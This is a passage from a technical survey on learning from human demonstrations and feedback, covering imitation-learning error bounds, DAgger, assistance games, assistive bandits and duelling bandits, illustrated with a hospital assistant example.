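With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 1{,}000$, this is 1,000, or every decision. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact calculation for a task where no recovery is possible. If errors are independent, the first one comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils that decision and all later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. Summed over all steps, the expected number of spoiled decisions is about 368. An assistant that is right 99.9 per cent of the time in the staff's situations could thus fail on more than a third of its requests, compared with one in a thousand if errors had no effect on later decisions.

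### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to collect corrections in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy act, and record every situation it reaches.
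3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set and go back to step 2.

The demonstrator may also take over some decisions in early iterations, when the policy is still poor. At the end, the developers keep the policy that does best on fresh runs.

The guarantee depends on how well the demonstrator can recover. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator makes every decision after it. Now imagine a series of hybrids, where hybrid $t$ lets the assistant make the first $t$ decisions and the staff make the rest. Hybrid 0 is the staff and hybrid $H$ is the assistant. Two neighbouring hybrids differ only in who makes decision $t$, so their costs differ by at most $u$ times the chance that the assistant gets this decision wrong. Adding up all $H$ differences gives

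$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le u\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}},$$

where $J$ is expected cost, $\pi^*$ the staff's policy and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ the assistant's error rate on the situations it reaches itself.

Online learning theory then bounds $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. Ross and colleagues treat each iteration as one round and define a policy's loss in that round as its error rate on the situations the current policy reached. A no-regret learner's average loss over $K$ iterations is at most $\varepsilon_K + \gamma_K$, where $\varepsilon_K$ is the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight and $\gamma_K$ is the average regret. At least one of the $K$ policies has a loss no higher than the average, so its cost exceeds the staff's by at most $uH(\varepsilon_K + \gamma_K)$.

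If $\varepsilon_K = 0.001$ and the staff can undo any mistake by losing $u = 10$ decisions, the loss per study is about 10 decisions once the regret is negligible. The loss is about 1 decision at $u = 1$ and about 1,000 at $u = 1{,}000$, which is no better than without live correction.

This comparison with copying assumes that both error rates are 0.001, which may not be true. Copying only has to fit the staff's situations, while $\varepsilon_K$ also covers any strange situations the early policies reached. A simple model might fit the staff's situations well but do badly on the strange ones.

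The theorem's guarantee can also require a lot of work from the demonstrator. Making the regret term negligible takes on the order of $uH$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, even when the losses are strongly convex, which those of neural networks are not. With $u = 10$, that is 10,000 studies, or 10 million corrected decisions, ten times the work that the hospital wanted to hand over.

DAgger needed far less in experiments. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a go-kart in a racing game from screen images, with a human demonstrator and about 1,000 labelled frames per iteration. After 15 iterations the kart never fell off the track. With plain copying, extra laps of demonstration brought no improvement because they were all much alike. In a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator, the copied policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator, a planning program, always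 jumped from some distance away, so its recordings included no examples of getting free. In a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. The learner's previous guess was a small part of the input, so its mistakes had little effect on its later guesses.

### When plain copying is enough

Live correction does not help in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues study tasks with $|\mathcal S|$ possible states at each step, where the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step. They prove that after $n$ demonstrations, any learner can lose on the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2/n$, even if it can choose its own actions in those $n$ episodes and query the demonstrator at every state it visits. In their construction, any action other than the demonstrator's leads to a dead end where there is nothing left to learn. The learner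 therefore learns most by following the demonstrator throughout, which gives it the same data as a recording. Copying achieves the same rate, so it is optimal for this family of tasks.

Rajaraman and colleagues used an accurate model of how actions change the situation to reduce the loss by a factor of at least $\sqrt H$, or about 32 for the hospital, without any live correction.

One of the two factors of $H$ in $H^2$ comes from the number of things to be learned, not from compounding errors. If the staff may follow a different rule at each of 1,000 steps, the learner has 1,000 times as much to learn as with a single rule. In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved that copying can avoid the quadratic dependence on $H$ when the same candidate policies are used for the whole task. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues restate the theorem in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). The theorem requires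 the learner to minimize the log loss, which means choosing the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most probable.

Suppose that a deterministic rule departs from the staff's choices somewhere in a study with probability $p$. It agrees with all of $n$ complete demonstrations with probability at most $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. With $N$ rules, the chance that any rule this bad agrees with every demonstration is at most $Ne^{-pn}$. For 1,024 rules and 1,000 demonstrations, with 95 per cent probability every rule that agrees with all the demonstrations has $p$ below 0.01. The assistant then loses at most about 10 decisions out of 1,000, and this share does not depend on $H$.

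The argument also explains what happens to the per-step error of 0.001. A rule with independent errors at that rate departs from the staff's actions in 63 per cent of studies, so ten demonstrations would probably eliminate every such rule. When one of the candidates is exactly right, more data keeps reducing $\varepsilon$. The quadratic bound is a practical concern mainly when $\varepsilon$ stops falling.

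A demonstrator who sometimes chooses at random is harder to copy than a deterministic one. A learner copying a deterministic demonstrator makes mistakes mainly in rare situations it never saw demonstrated, and the chance of meeting one falls as $1/n$. If the demonstrator is random, the learner must also estimate the probability of each action, and the errors in these estimates shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$.

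The published bounds use different reward scales. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so the total can reach $H$, while Foster and colleagues put a separate limit on the total. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) converts both to a scale where the total reward is at most 1, and the table uses the same scale. The table assumes $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 10$, $H = 1{,}000$, $N = 1{,}024$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the demonstrator's total reward. It ignores constants and all logarithmic factors except $\ln N$.

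| Method or limit | Demonstrator | Share of total reward lost | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, with error rate $\varepsilon$ | Deterministic | $\varepsilon H$ | 100% |
| DAgger, with error rate $\varepsilon$ on its own situations | Deterministic | $u\varepsilon$ | 1% |
| Any method, if every step may have its own rule | Deterministic | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert H/n$ | 100% |
| Copying with log loss, one of $N$ policies correct | Deterministic | $\ln N/n$ | 0.7% |
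| Copying with log loss, one of $N$ policies correct | Random | $\sigma\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ | 4% |
| Lower bound for any method | Deterministic | $1/n$ | 0.1% |
| Lower bound for any method | Random | $\sigma/\sqrt n$ | 1.6% |

These lower bounds are for the worst case. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) notes, in its account of earlier work, that live correction can still need far fewer demonstrations on tasks where the demonstrator can recover from a mistake with little added loss.

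The good results for plain copying also require that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator, that the learner can reproduce actions exactly, and that the recordings show the behaviour the developers want.

### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

A staff member may recognize an applicant's voice, while the assistant sees only a form. In that case, no amount of data brings $\varepsilon$ to zero. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes, and argue that it therefore has to interact with its environment.

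How much live correction helps depends on whether, and how quickly, the learner can recover from a mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small tasks in which the learner errs at rate $\varepsilon$. Copying can lose on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$ in all three, even where a single correct action would be enough to recover. DAgger loses on the order of $k\varepsilon H$ where recovery takes $k$ steps. Where recovery is impossible, every method can lose $\varepsilon H^2$, even with a live demonstrator.

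A demonstrator's corrections can be useless. Suppose the staff settle every doubtful request by phoning the applicant, which the assistant cannot do. Every correction is then "phone", so the assistant cannot learn from them which of its own options is next best. If a task contains 20 such requests and only one sequence of approvals and refusals turns out well, there are about a million sequences to search. The assistant also needs someone to tell it how each attempt turned out.

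*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies this goal of finding the best policy in a class that may contain no good one. Without a demonstrator, the number of attempts a learner needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner can restart the task from chosen states. The phone example shows that this can remain true with access to an expert.

Knowing what kind of reward the demonstrator pursues does not replace a matching policy either. In one-step tasks, a learner can learn from demonstrations if it knows a class of rewards that contains the true one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proved that this is not enough for two-step tasks, even with live interaction, because the number of rounds may have to grow with the number of possible situations.

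### Continuous actions

An assistant that only approves or refuses can match the staff exactly, but a hospital robot that copies a nurse's hand movements can only come close, because its actions are real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner may estimate a smooth function to within $1/n$ and still almost never give exactly the right value. Proofs that count exact agreement therefore don't apply to continuous actions.

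An imitator's errors can grow exponentially even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. If the imitator is also smooth and chooses its action from the current state alone, with either no randomness or the same amount in every state, its error in operation over $H$ steps can be on the order of $1.05^H$ times its error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling. An error of 0.001 that grows by 5 per cent per step passes 1 after 142 steps.

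The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. In a simulation of such a task, policies that did nothing or acted at random ended up with smaller errors than every learned policy.

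Changing the imitator can make this construction fail. Simchowitz and colleagues obtained smaller errors from policies whose randomness varies with the state, and even smaller errors from policies that commit to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also limit error growth, as does knowledge of the system's dynamics. But if the system is unstable, no method that relies on recorded demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

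### Demonstrators who slip

The case for live correction is strongest when demonstrators make mistakes that the learner should not copy. Sriraman and colleagues assume that at each step, with probability $\eta$, an action drawn from some noise distribution replaces the one the demonstrator intended. The learner has to do as well as the demonstrator would without these mistakes.

When the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $\eta$ is the probability that the demonstrator slips at each step and $H$ is the number of steps. A slip changes everything recorded after it, so the later steps of a correct run appear only in recordings with no earlier slip, and these are rare when runs are long. With live correction, the learner's own action determines the next situation, so a demonstrator's slip affects only one label.

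Suppose the staff slip on 1 per cent of decisions, $H$ is 1,000, one of 1,024 deterministic rules is right, and the hospital will accept a loss of 1 per cent. Ignoring constants, the upper bound for copying is about 16 million demonstrations, while the bound for live correction is about 720 corrected runs. Sriraman and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only recordings can avoid the exponential growth. Their live method works without knowledge of the slip rate or the kind of noise, provided that the intended action stays clearly more likely than any other. With two possible actions, this means a slip rate below one half. For demonstrators who also choose at random, their general bound requires the noise to be known and grows with $H^2$.

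The experiments concern on-policy distillation, in which a student language model writes an answer and a teacher model judges each token (a word or part of a word) given what the student has written so far. In one task, models added 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step, and the teacher made errors on a fifth of tokens and wrote nonsense after its first error. Models trained with the new method reached perfect accuracy, while those trained by copying or by the standard form of distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions. When the teacher made no errors, models learned fastest by copying.

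The result relies on the demonstrator making only accidental slips and giving a fresh answer in every situation the learner reaches. If the staff share a mistaken belief about the law, live correction will teach the assistant that belief.

### When many answers are right

Copying can also be needlessly strict, because a letter to a patient has many acceptable wordings. Suppose that each of 1,024 candidate rules defines an infinite set of acceptable letters. In each round, the assistant writes a letter that the staff have not yet shown it. The staff then show it a new acceptable letter, but never tell it whether its own was acceptable. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) proved in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that the assistant can write any number of letters this way with at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ unacceptable ones.

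Their algorithm builds on the framework of Joshi and colleagues for learning from correct answers. It uses the doubling vote described earlier for learning a person's values, but updates the votes after every letter because the assistant doesn't know which of its letters were mistakes.

The last mistake may come very late. If two rules have exactly 100,000 acceptable letters in common, the assistant can write those without error and make its only mistake afterwards. For a finite list of rules, one algorithm achieves both the mistake bound and the earliest possible guarantee on when the last mistake occurs. For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that these two goals conflict. Their method makes on the order of $\log i$ mistakes if the $i$th rule is the true one, but any method that matches previous guarantees on when the last mistake occurs must make a number of mistakes proportional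 to $i$.

Each letter counts as a single action here, and an unacceptable letter does not affect what the staff show next, so errors cannot compound. The bound also doesn't require variety, so an assistant that only changed the date on one acceptable letter would satisfy it.

### Deciding whether live correction is worth its cost

The results suggest an order in which to check the facts about a task and its demonstrator:

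1. **Does copying lead the assistant into trouble?** Train it on recordings, let it handle a few studies under supervision, and have the staff label its decisions. If its error rate is about the same as on recordings it was not trained on, errors are not compounding and live correction has little to add.
2. **Is the error rate still falling?** If it keeps dropping as demonstrations accumulate, more recordings may be enough. If it levels off, the assistant probably lacks information or options that the staff have. Ask whether the staff's answers are actions it can actually take.
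3. **Can the staff recover?** Let them take over after a deliberate mistake, in a simulator or on dummy files, and measure the extra cost $u$. If $u$ is close to $H$, the assistant needs a way to ask before it acts, because correction afterwards comes too late.
4. **How often do the staff slip?** Compare the slip rate with $1/H$. In a task of 1,000 steps, one slip per 10,000 decisions leaves about 90 per cent of recordings clean, while one per 100 leaves almost none.
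5. **Are the actions continuous?** If so, find out whether the system is stable without control. If it is, try policies that commit to several actions at a time and more varied demonstrations. If it isn't, recordings alone may not be enough.
6. **What would the corrections cost?** Count the labels, and also the harm the assistant does while it is still learning. An accurate simulator reduces that harm and may make live correction unnecessary.

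Suppose the hospital's error rate has levelled off at 0.001 and the staff can repair any mistake with a loss of 10 decisions. In the worst case, copying loses 368 decisions per study, or 368,000 over the thousand studies. Live correction would reduce this to about 10,000 if the error rate stayed at 0.001 in the situations the assistant reaches. Fifteen rounds of one study each, as many rounds as the go-kart needed, would take 15,000 labels and be well worth the effort, but collecting the theorem's 10 million labels would not. The hospital would have to test which figure is closer for its own task, and it could stop once further rounds no longer reduced the error rate.

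## When the person and the assistant both adapt

In the settings so far, the overseer has not taken into account how the assistant learns. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the person demonstrates the best policy even if a different one would teach more. People who know they are training someone often choose clear examples instead, and change their approach when the learner misunderstands. The assistant should then interpret their actions differently, so the best behaviour for each side depends on what the other does.

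### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game in which the person and the assistant share one reward. Many later papers call it an assistance game. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$, and both players know these probabilities. At every step, both players see the current state, act, observe each other's action and receive the shared reward. This gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although the reward doesn't explicitly include either aim.

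To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The decision-maker here is an imaginary coordinator who knows only what both players know. The POMDP's state is the state of the world together with $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a list of instructions, one for each possible $\theta$. The person follows the instruction for the true $\theta$, and the coordinator learns something about $\theta$ from the resulting action. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the world's state and the assistant's current beliefs about $\theta$.

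Even after the reduction, if the person has four possible actions and $\theta$ has 20 possible values, the coordinator must choose among $4^{20}$ lists of instructions, or about a trillion, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to search over these lists. Because the person knows everything relevant, a planner that has fixed the assistant's future replies can calculate what the person would do for each $\theta$. The method also allows for a person who sometimes chooses a worse action, provided the planner knows how the probability of each action depends on its value.

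### Why teaching beats expert demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting optimally in isolation can be the wrong way for a person to demonstrate their preferences to a robot. In their example, the person shows the robot which office supplies to make. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

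A person with $\theta = 0.49$ who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the 92 staples are worth $92(1-\theta) = 51$, the same as the mixed choice. But averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because an ordinary demonstration usually leads the robot to the right choice.

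In the paper's experiment, simulated people steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run, and the robot acted alone in the second half. Some went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there. Others chose routes that taught the robot more, for instance by visiting several good areas. Each condition used 500 randomly drawn rewards. Regret was the value the robot could have achieved with the true reward minus the value it achieved with its estimate. The teaching routes led to lower regret with both three and ten reward features.

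This regret is the gap left after one demonstration, whereas the regret in earlier sections adds up over many rounds. The theorems describe optimal play and do not bound what the players lose while they learn to work together. The reduction to a POMDP assumes that someone can program both players in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged is infeasible when one player is a person.

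### A repeated game and assistance regret

A guarantee for learning over time came ten years later. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a repeated game and gave efficient learning algorithms for both players. Suppose the hospital's privacy officer reads each request and knows which of 20 possible preferences applies to it. The officer can pass this on only by entering one of $M = 4$ codes. The assistant then chooses one of $K = 10$ formats for the file, from a complete copy to an anonymous summary. Each round has three steps:

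1. The officer sees the preference $\theta_t$ and enters a code.
2. The assistant sees the code, but not the preference, and chooses a format.
3. Both players see the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the preference, the code and the format.

The preference can change in every round, but the environment must fix the whole sequence before play begins. This game is simpler than the original in that one round's choices do not affect the next round's situation. The officer can work out what every combination of code and format would have earned, while the assistant learns only what its own choice earned.

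A policy for the officer, $\pi_P$, assigns a code to each preference, and a policy for the assistant, $\pi_A$, assigns a format to each code. Assistance regret compares what the two earn together with what their best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues multiply the comparator's total by a fraction $\alpha$:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_P,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_P,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_P^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta_t\big).$$

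With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary regret for the pair. Their bounds use $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.632.

### Why the guarantee covers only 63 per cent

The hospital has $4^{20}\times 10^4$ pairs of policies, or about $10^{16}$. But once the assistant's policy is known, the officer's best reply is easy to find. For each preference, the officer enters the code that leads to the highest reward, so the problem reduces to choosing one format for each code.

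Think of the assistant's policy as a set $S$ of code-and-format combinations, with at most one for each code. (This constraint is an example of a matroid, a type of constraint that makes many selection problems easier.) The value of the set for a preference $\theta$ is the reward of its best combination:

$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a_P,\,a_A)\in S} r(a_P,a_A;\theta).$$

This function is submodular, which means adding a combination helps less when the set already contains more. A combination worth 0.8 adds 0.8 to an empty set but only 0.3 to a set that already contains one worth 0.5.

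Efficient algorithms can approximately maximize submodular functions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use one that first solves an easier problem, in which each code may have fractional shares of several formats. It then picks a single format for each code at random, using the shares as probabilities. Suppose that $k$ codes each give a share of $1/k$ to a format that suits some preference perfectly. If the random choices are independent, at least one of these formats is picked with probability $1-(1-1/k)^k$, which falls towards $1-1/e$ as $k$ grows. In general, the random choice preserves at least a fraction $1-1/e$ of the fractional solution's value on average.

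No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve if they may sometimes miss a "yes" but never give a false one. Most computer scientists believe RP does not include all of NP. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. If the preferences are the elements, each format is the set of preferences it satisfies, and there are $k$ codes, then the best pair of policies solves the coverage problem. Finding a solution better than $1-1/e$ of the best is NP-hard. The theorem rules out any algorithm that takes polynomial time per round and whose regret, for a larger $\alpha$, is polynomial in the size of the game and grows more slowly than some power of $T$ below 1.

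This limit applies to games that may grow without bound. The hospital has only $10^4$ assistant policies, so a planner could evaluate all of them with a version of Hedge that rarely switches, and the hospital would not have to accept $\alpha = 0.632$. With 20 codes there would be $10^{20}$ policies, too many to evaluate.

### Splitting the regret

The officer and the assistant must also coordinate. In the proposed method, the officer runs a planner, an algorithm that proposes a complete pair of policies each round based on past preferences. The officer follows the first half of the pair. The assistant doesn't know the other half and learns from rewards alone. Adding and subtracting the total that the planner's pairs would have earned gives

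$$R_T^{\alpha} = \underbrace{\big(\alpha\cdot\text{best pair} - \text{planner's pairs}\big)}_{\text{planning error}} + \underbrace{\big(\text{planner's pairs} - \text{actual play}\big)}_{\text{cost of coordination}}.$$

The planning error is the planner's regret, of order $MK\sqrt T$. To bound the loss from coordination, suppose the planner changes its pair $S$ times. Between changes, the assistant is compared with one fixed policy, so its total shortfall is at most its tracking regret against a comparator that changes $S$ times. For each code, the assistant can run a separate copy of Fixed-Share, a standard algorithm that adapts when the best option changes. The assistant's tracking regret is then of order $M\sqrt{KTS}$, up to logarithmic factors.

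The planner should therefore change its mind rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when it does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues built a planner that changes its pair at most about $\sqrt{MKT}$ times, again up to logarithmic factors. It reuses the same random numbers in every round, so its formats change only when the underlying shares do. Substituting this for $S$ gives assistance regret of order

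$$M^{5/4}K^{3/4}\,T^{3/4} + MK\sqrt T.$$

The rate improves to $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the two players agree beforehand on a map from sequences of codes to assistant policies and on a random string of codes to use as an alarm. Whenever the planner changes its pair, the officer enters the alarm and then the sequence for the assistant's new policy. The alarm is long enough that it appears by accident with probability at most $1/T$. No method can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate, because with only one code the game becomes an ordinary online learning problem.

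Suppose the best pair would earn 90,000 over 100,000 requests. The target is then $0.632\times 90{,}000$, or about 56,900, and the players may fall short of it by the regret. As the number of requests grows, the guarantee approaches 63.2 per cent of what the best pair would earn. This guarantee can be weak. If 60 per cent of requests called for the same format, an assistant that ignored the codes and always used that format would earn 60,000, which is more than the target.

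The guarantee also becomes useful only after a very large number of requests. For 100,000 requests, the alarm is 17 codes long and spelling out a policy takes another seven, so each change uses 24 requests. Even with constants dropped, the theorem allows the planner about 23,000 changes, which would require far more than 100,000 requests. With four codes and ten formats, the $\sqrt T$ bound guarantees nothing until roughly 50 million requests, and the $T^{3/4}$ bound guarantees nothing until about ten trillion. Actual performance could be much better, but the theorem does not show that it would be.

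### When preferences react to past play

Both bounds assume that the sequence of preferences does not depend on how the players behave. If the environment can react, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that with $M \ge 2$ codes, some games force regret of at least

$$\frac{M-1}{2M+2}\,T.$$

For the hospital's four codes, that is 30,000 over 100,000 requests.

To see why, suppose five preferences can arise, each with its own format, and the reward is 1 if the assistant chooses the right format and 0 otherwise. The codes serve only as signals. The least common preference arose in at most a fifth of the rounds, so a pair of policies chosen in hindsight to give each of the other four its own code earns a total reward of at least 80,000.

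During play, the environment can always pick a preference that the pair serves correctly at most half the time. To do better on a preference, the pair needs a code that the assistant answers in the right format with probability above one half. Each code can do this for only one format, so four codes cover at most four of the five preferences, and the environment picks one that is not covered. The players therefore earn at most 50,000 on average, which leaves the gap of 30,000.

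Hedge has sublinear regret even against an adversary that reacts to its past actions. Here, however, the officer and the assistant make their random choices independently. If they could secretly share a new random draw each round, they could leave out a different preference each time and serve any preference correctly with 80 per cent probability.

The lower bound uses $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 1-1/e$, the same argument gives no lower bound for two or three codes, and for four codes it gives a lower bound on the loss of only about 570 over 100,000 requests. But the loss is still linear in $T$, and it approaches 13 per cent of $T$ as the number of codes grows. This matters for the hospital because applicants who notice how the assistant treats certain requests may change what they ask for.

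### What the person has to do

For the $T^{3/4}$ bound, the assistant can use any algorithm with the best possible rate of tracking regret. For the $\sqrt T$ bound, it has to watch for the alarm and adopt the policy that the officer then spells out. The officer's task is much harder. The planner works from a set of 40 numbers, one for each combination of code and format. In each round, the officer has to update a complicated probability distribution over such sets, then either keep the current set, as in most rounds, or draw a new one. The officer must also know what every combination would have earned, and must follow the planner even when the assistant has not caught up and a different code would work better at that moment.

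Software could do these calculations, but the officer would have to enter each preference into it, and the software could simply pass that preference on to the assistant. The theorem seems better suited to two programs that can exchange only short messages than to a person and a program.

People do not reliably keep their regret low when left to themselves. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, analysed an experiment in which 120 people, in groups of five, bid for advertising positions in 1,500 simulated auctions. They compared each person's earnings in the second half with what the best fixed bid would have earned. Participants for whom a click was worth the most fell short by less than 6 per cent, while those for whom it was worth the least fell short by more than 50 per cent. Participants also changed their bids increasingly often during the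 game, whereas the assistance theorem requires that the person's policy rarely change. Auctions are competitive, so people might behave more steadily with an assistant that shares their goals.

Other guarantees need only weaker assumptions about the person. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a person who is still learning which option is best. In each round the person suggests an option, the assistant chooses that option or another, and only the person sees the reward. If the person already knows the best option and only makes random mistakes, the assistant can choose the option suggested most often so far. With two options whose average rewards differ by 1, and a person who suggests the better one 60 per cent of the time, this strategy's total expected regret is at most about 50, however many rounds there are.

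The same assistant can fail with a person who is still learning. If the better option does badly at first, the person may stop suggesting it. An assistant that copies the person will then never try it again, so regret can grow linearly. Chan and colleagues proved that average regret tends to zero if the assistant occasionally tries every option, at a decreasing rate, and the person suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

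A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and the person repeats the last option after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. This person has linear regret when acting alone. But each of the person's suggestions reveals the previous reward, so an assistant that knows the habit can run the best bandit algorithm on the person's behalf.

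An assistant that wrongly expects a person to teach it can do worse than one that doesn't expect teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who simply pursues the reward, with one who teaches. It pairs each with two robots: a literal robot, which responds as well as possible to a literal person, and a pedagogic robot, which responds as well as possible to a teacher. With a teacher, the pedagogic robot therefore earns at least as much reward as the literal robot. If teaching the literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it, the literal robot earns at least as much with a teacher as with a literal person. With a literal person, the literal robot earns at least as much as the pedagogic robot.

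The worst of the four combinations is therefore a robot that expects teaching paired with a person who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people moving around a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching inferred the reward slightly less accurately than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of those people better than the literal model did.

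Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the next block must go at the side, while the second allows the side or the top. A literal robot that gives the first shape probability $b$ raises this to $2b/(1+b)$ when the person places a block at the side. If $b$ is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot completes the second shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects teaching infers the first shape from a block at the side, because someone who wanted the second would have chosen the top.

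Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. The participants in Milli and Dragan's data could not see a robot's response and try again, so that experiment does not show whether they are right. But the new method is exact only for games in which a single action can reveal the goal, and finding optimal policies for assistance games in general is still too slow to do during interaction.

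Developers can also train an assistant against a model of how people behave and test the result. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero* for house building in Minecraft, a task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In simulation, a model of a person working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71 per cent of a house. With the assistant's help, the same model took 158 actions and completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The players did not have to follow a prescribed algorithm, but the method has no regret bound.

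## When the person only says which of two answers is better

Hospital staff may struggle to write the ideal letter to a refused applicant, or to score a draft out of ten, but they can usually say which of two drafts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of adapting language models, relies on these comparisons. Developers collect people's choices between two answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, or whether either answer is acceptable.

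### Duelling bandits

Suppose the hospital has $K = 10$ templates for refusal letters. In each round the assistant picks two of them, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and a staff member chooses between the results. Theorists call this problem a duelling bandit. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that the staff prefer $a$ to $b$. A template that wins more than half of its comparisons against every other template is a Condorcet winner. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against such a winner $k^*$ by

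$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big[P(k^*,a_t)+P(k^*,b_t)-1\big].$$

A round adds no regret only if both templates are the winner. To keep its regret low, the assistant must eventually show the staff two copies of the same letter, and it learns nothing from their choice.

Suppose the staff prefer the best template to each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and the other nine are equally good. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives a formula for how many comparisons an algorithm needs to rule out an inferior option, if its regret is to grow more slowly than any power of $T$. Over a million rounds, the assistant needs about 690 comparisons for each inferior template. Each comparison adds 0.05 to the regret, so the total is about 310. If the staff prefer the best template only 55 per cent of the time, each comparison adds half as much regret but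 the assistant needs four times as many, so the total doubles to about 620. In general, the unavoidable regret is of order $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the probability that the best template beats template $i$, minus one half.

Saha and Gaillard match this rate by making two ordinary bandit learners compete. One learner picks $a_t$, the other picks $b_t$, and the loser of the comparison suffers a loss of 1. The two losses therefore always add up to 1. If each learner had instead played some template $k$ against the other's actual choice, their expected losses would have added up to $2 - P(k,a_t) - P(k,b_t)$. Subtracting this from 1 and summing over the rounds gives the learners' combined regret:

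$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[P(k,a_t)+P(k,b_t)-1\big] = 2R_T.$$

The duelling regret is thus the average of two ordinary bandit regrets, so any bound for ordinary bandits that holds against an adversary also applies to it. With a suitable bandit algorithm, the same method also has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 3,200 here, when an adversary changes the preferences in every round.

### When no answer is best

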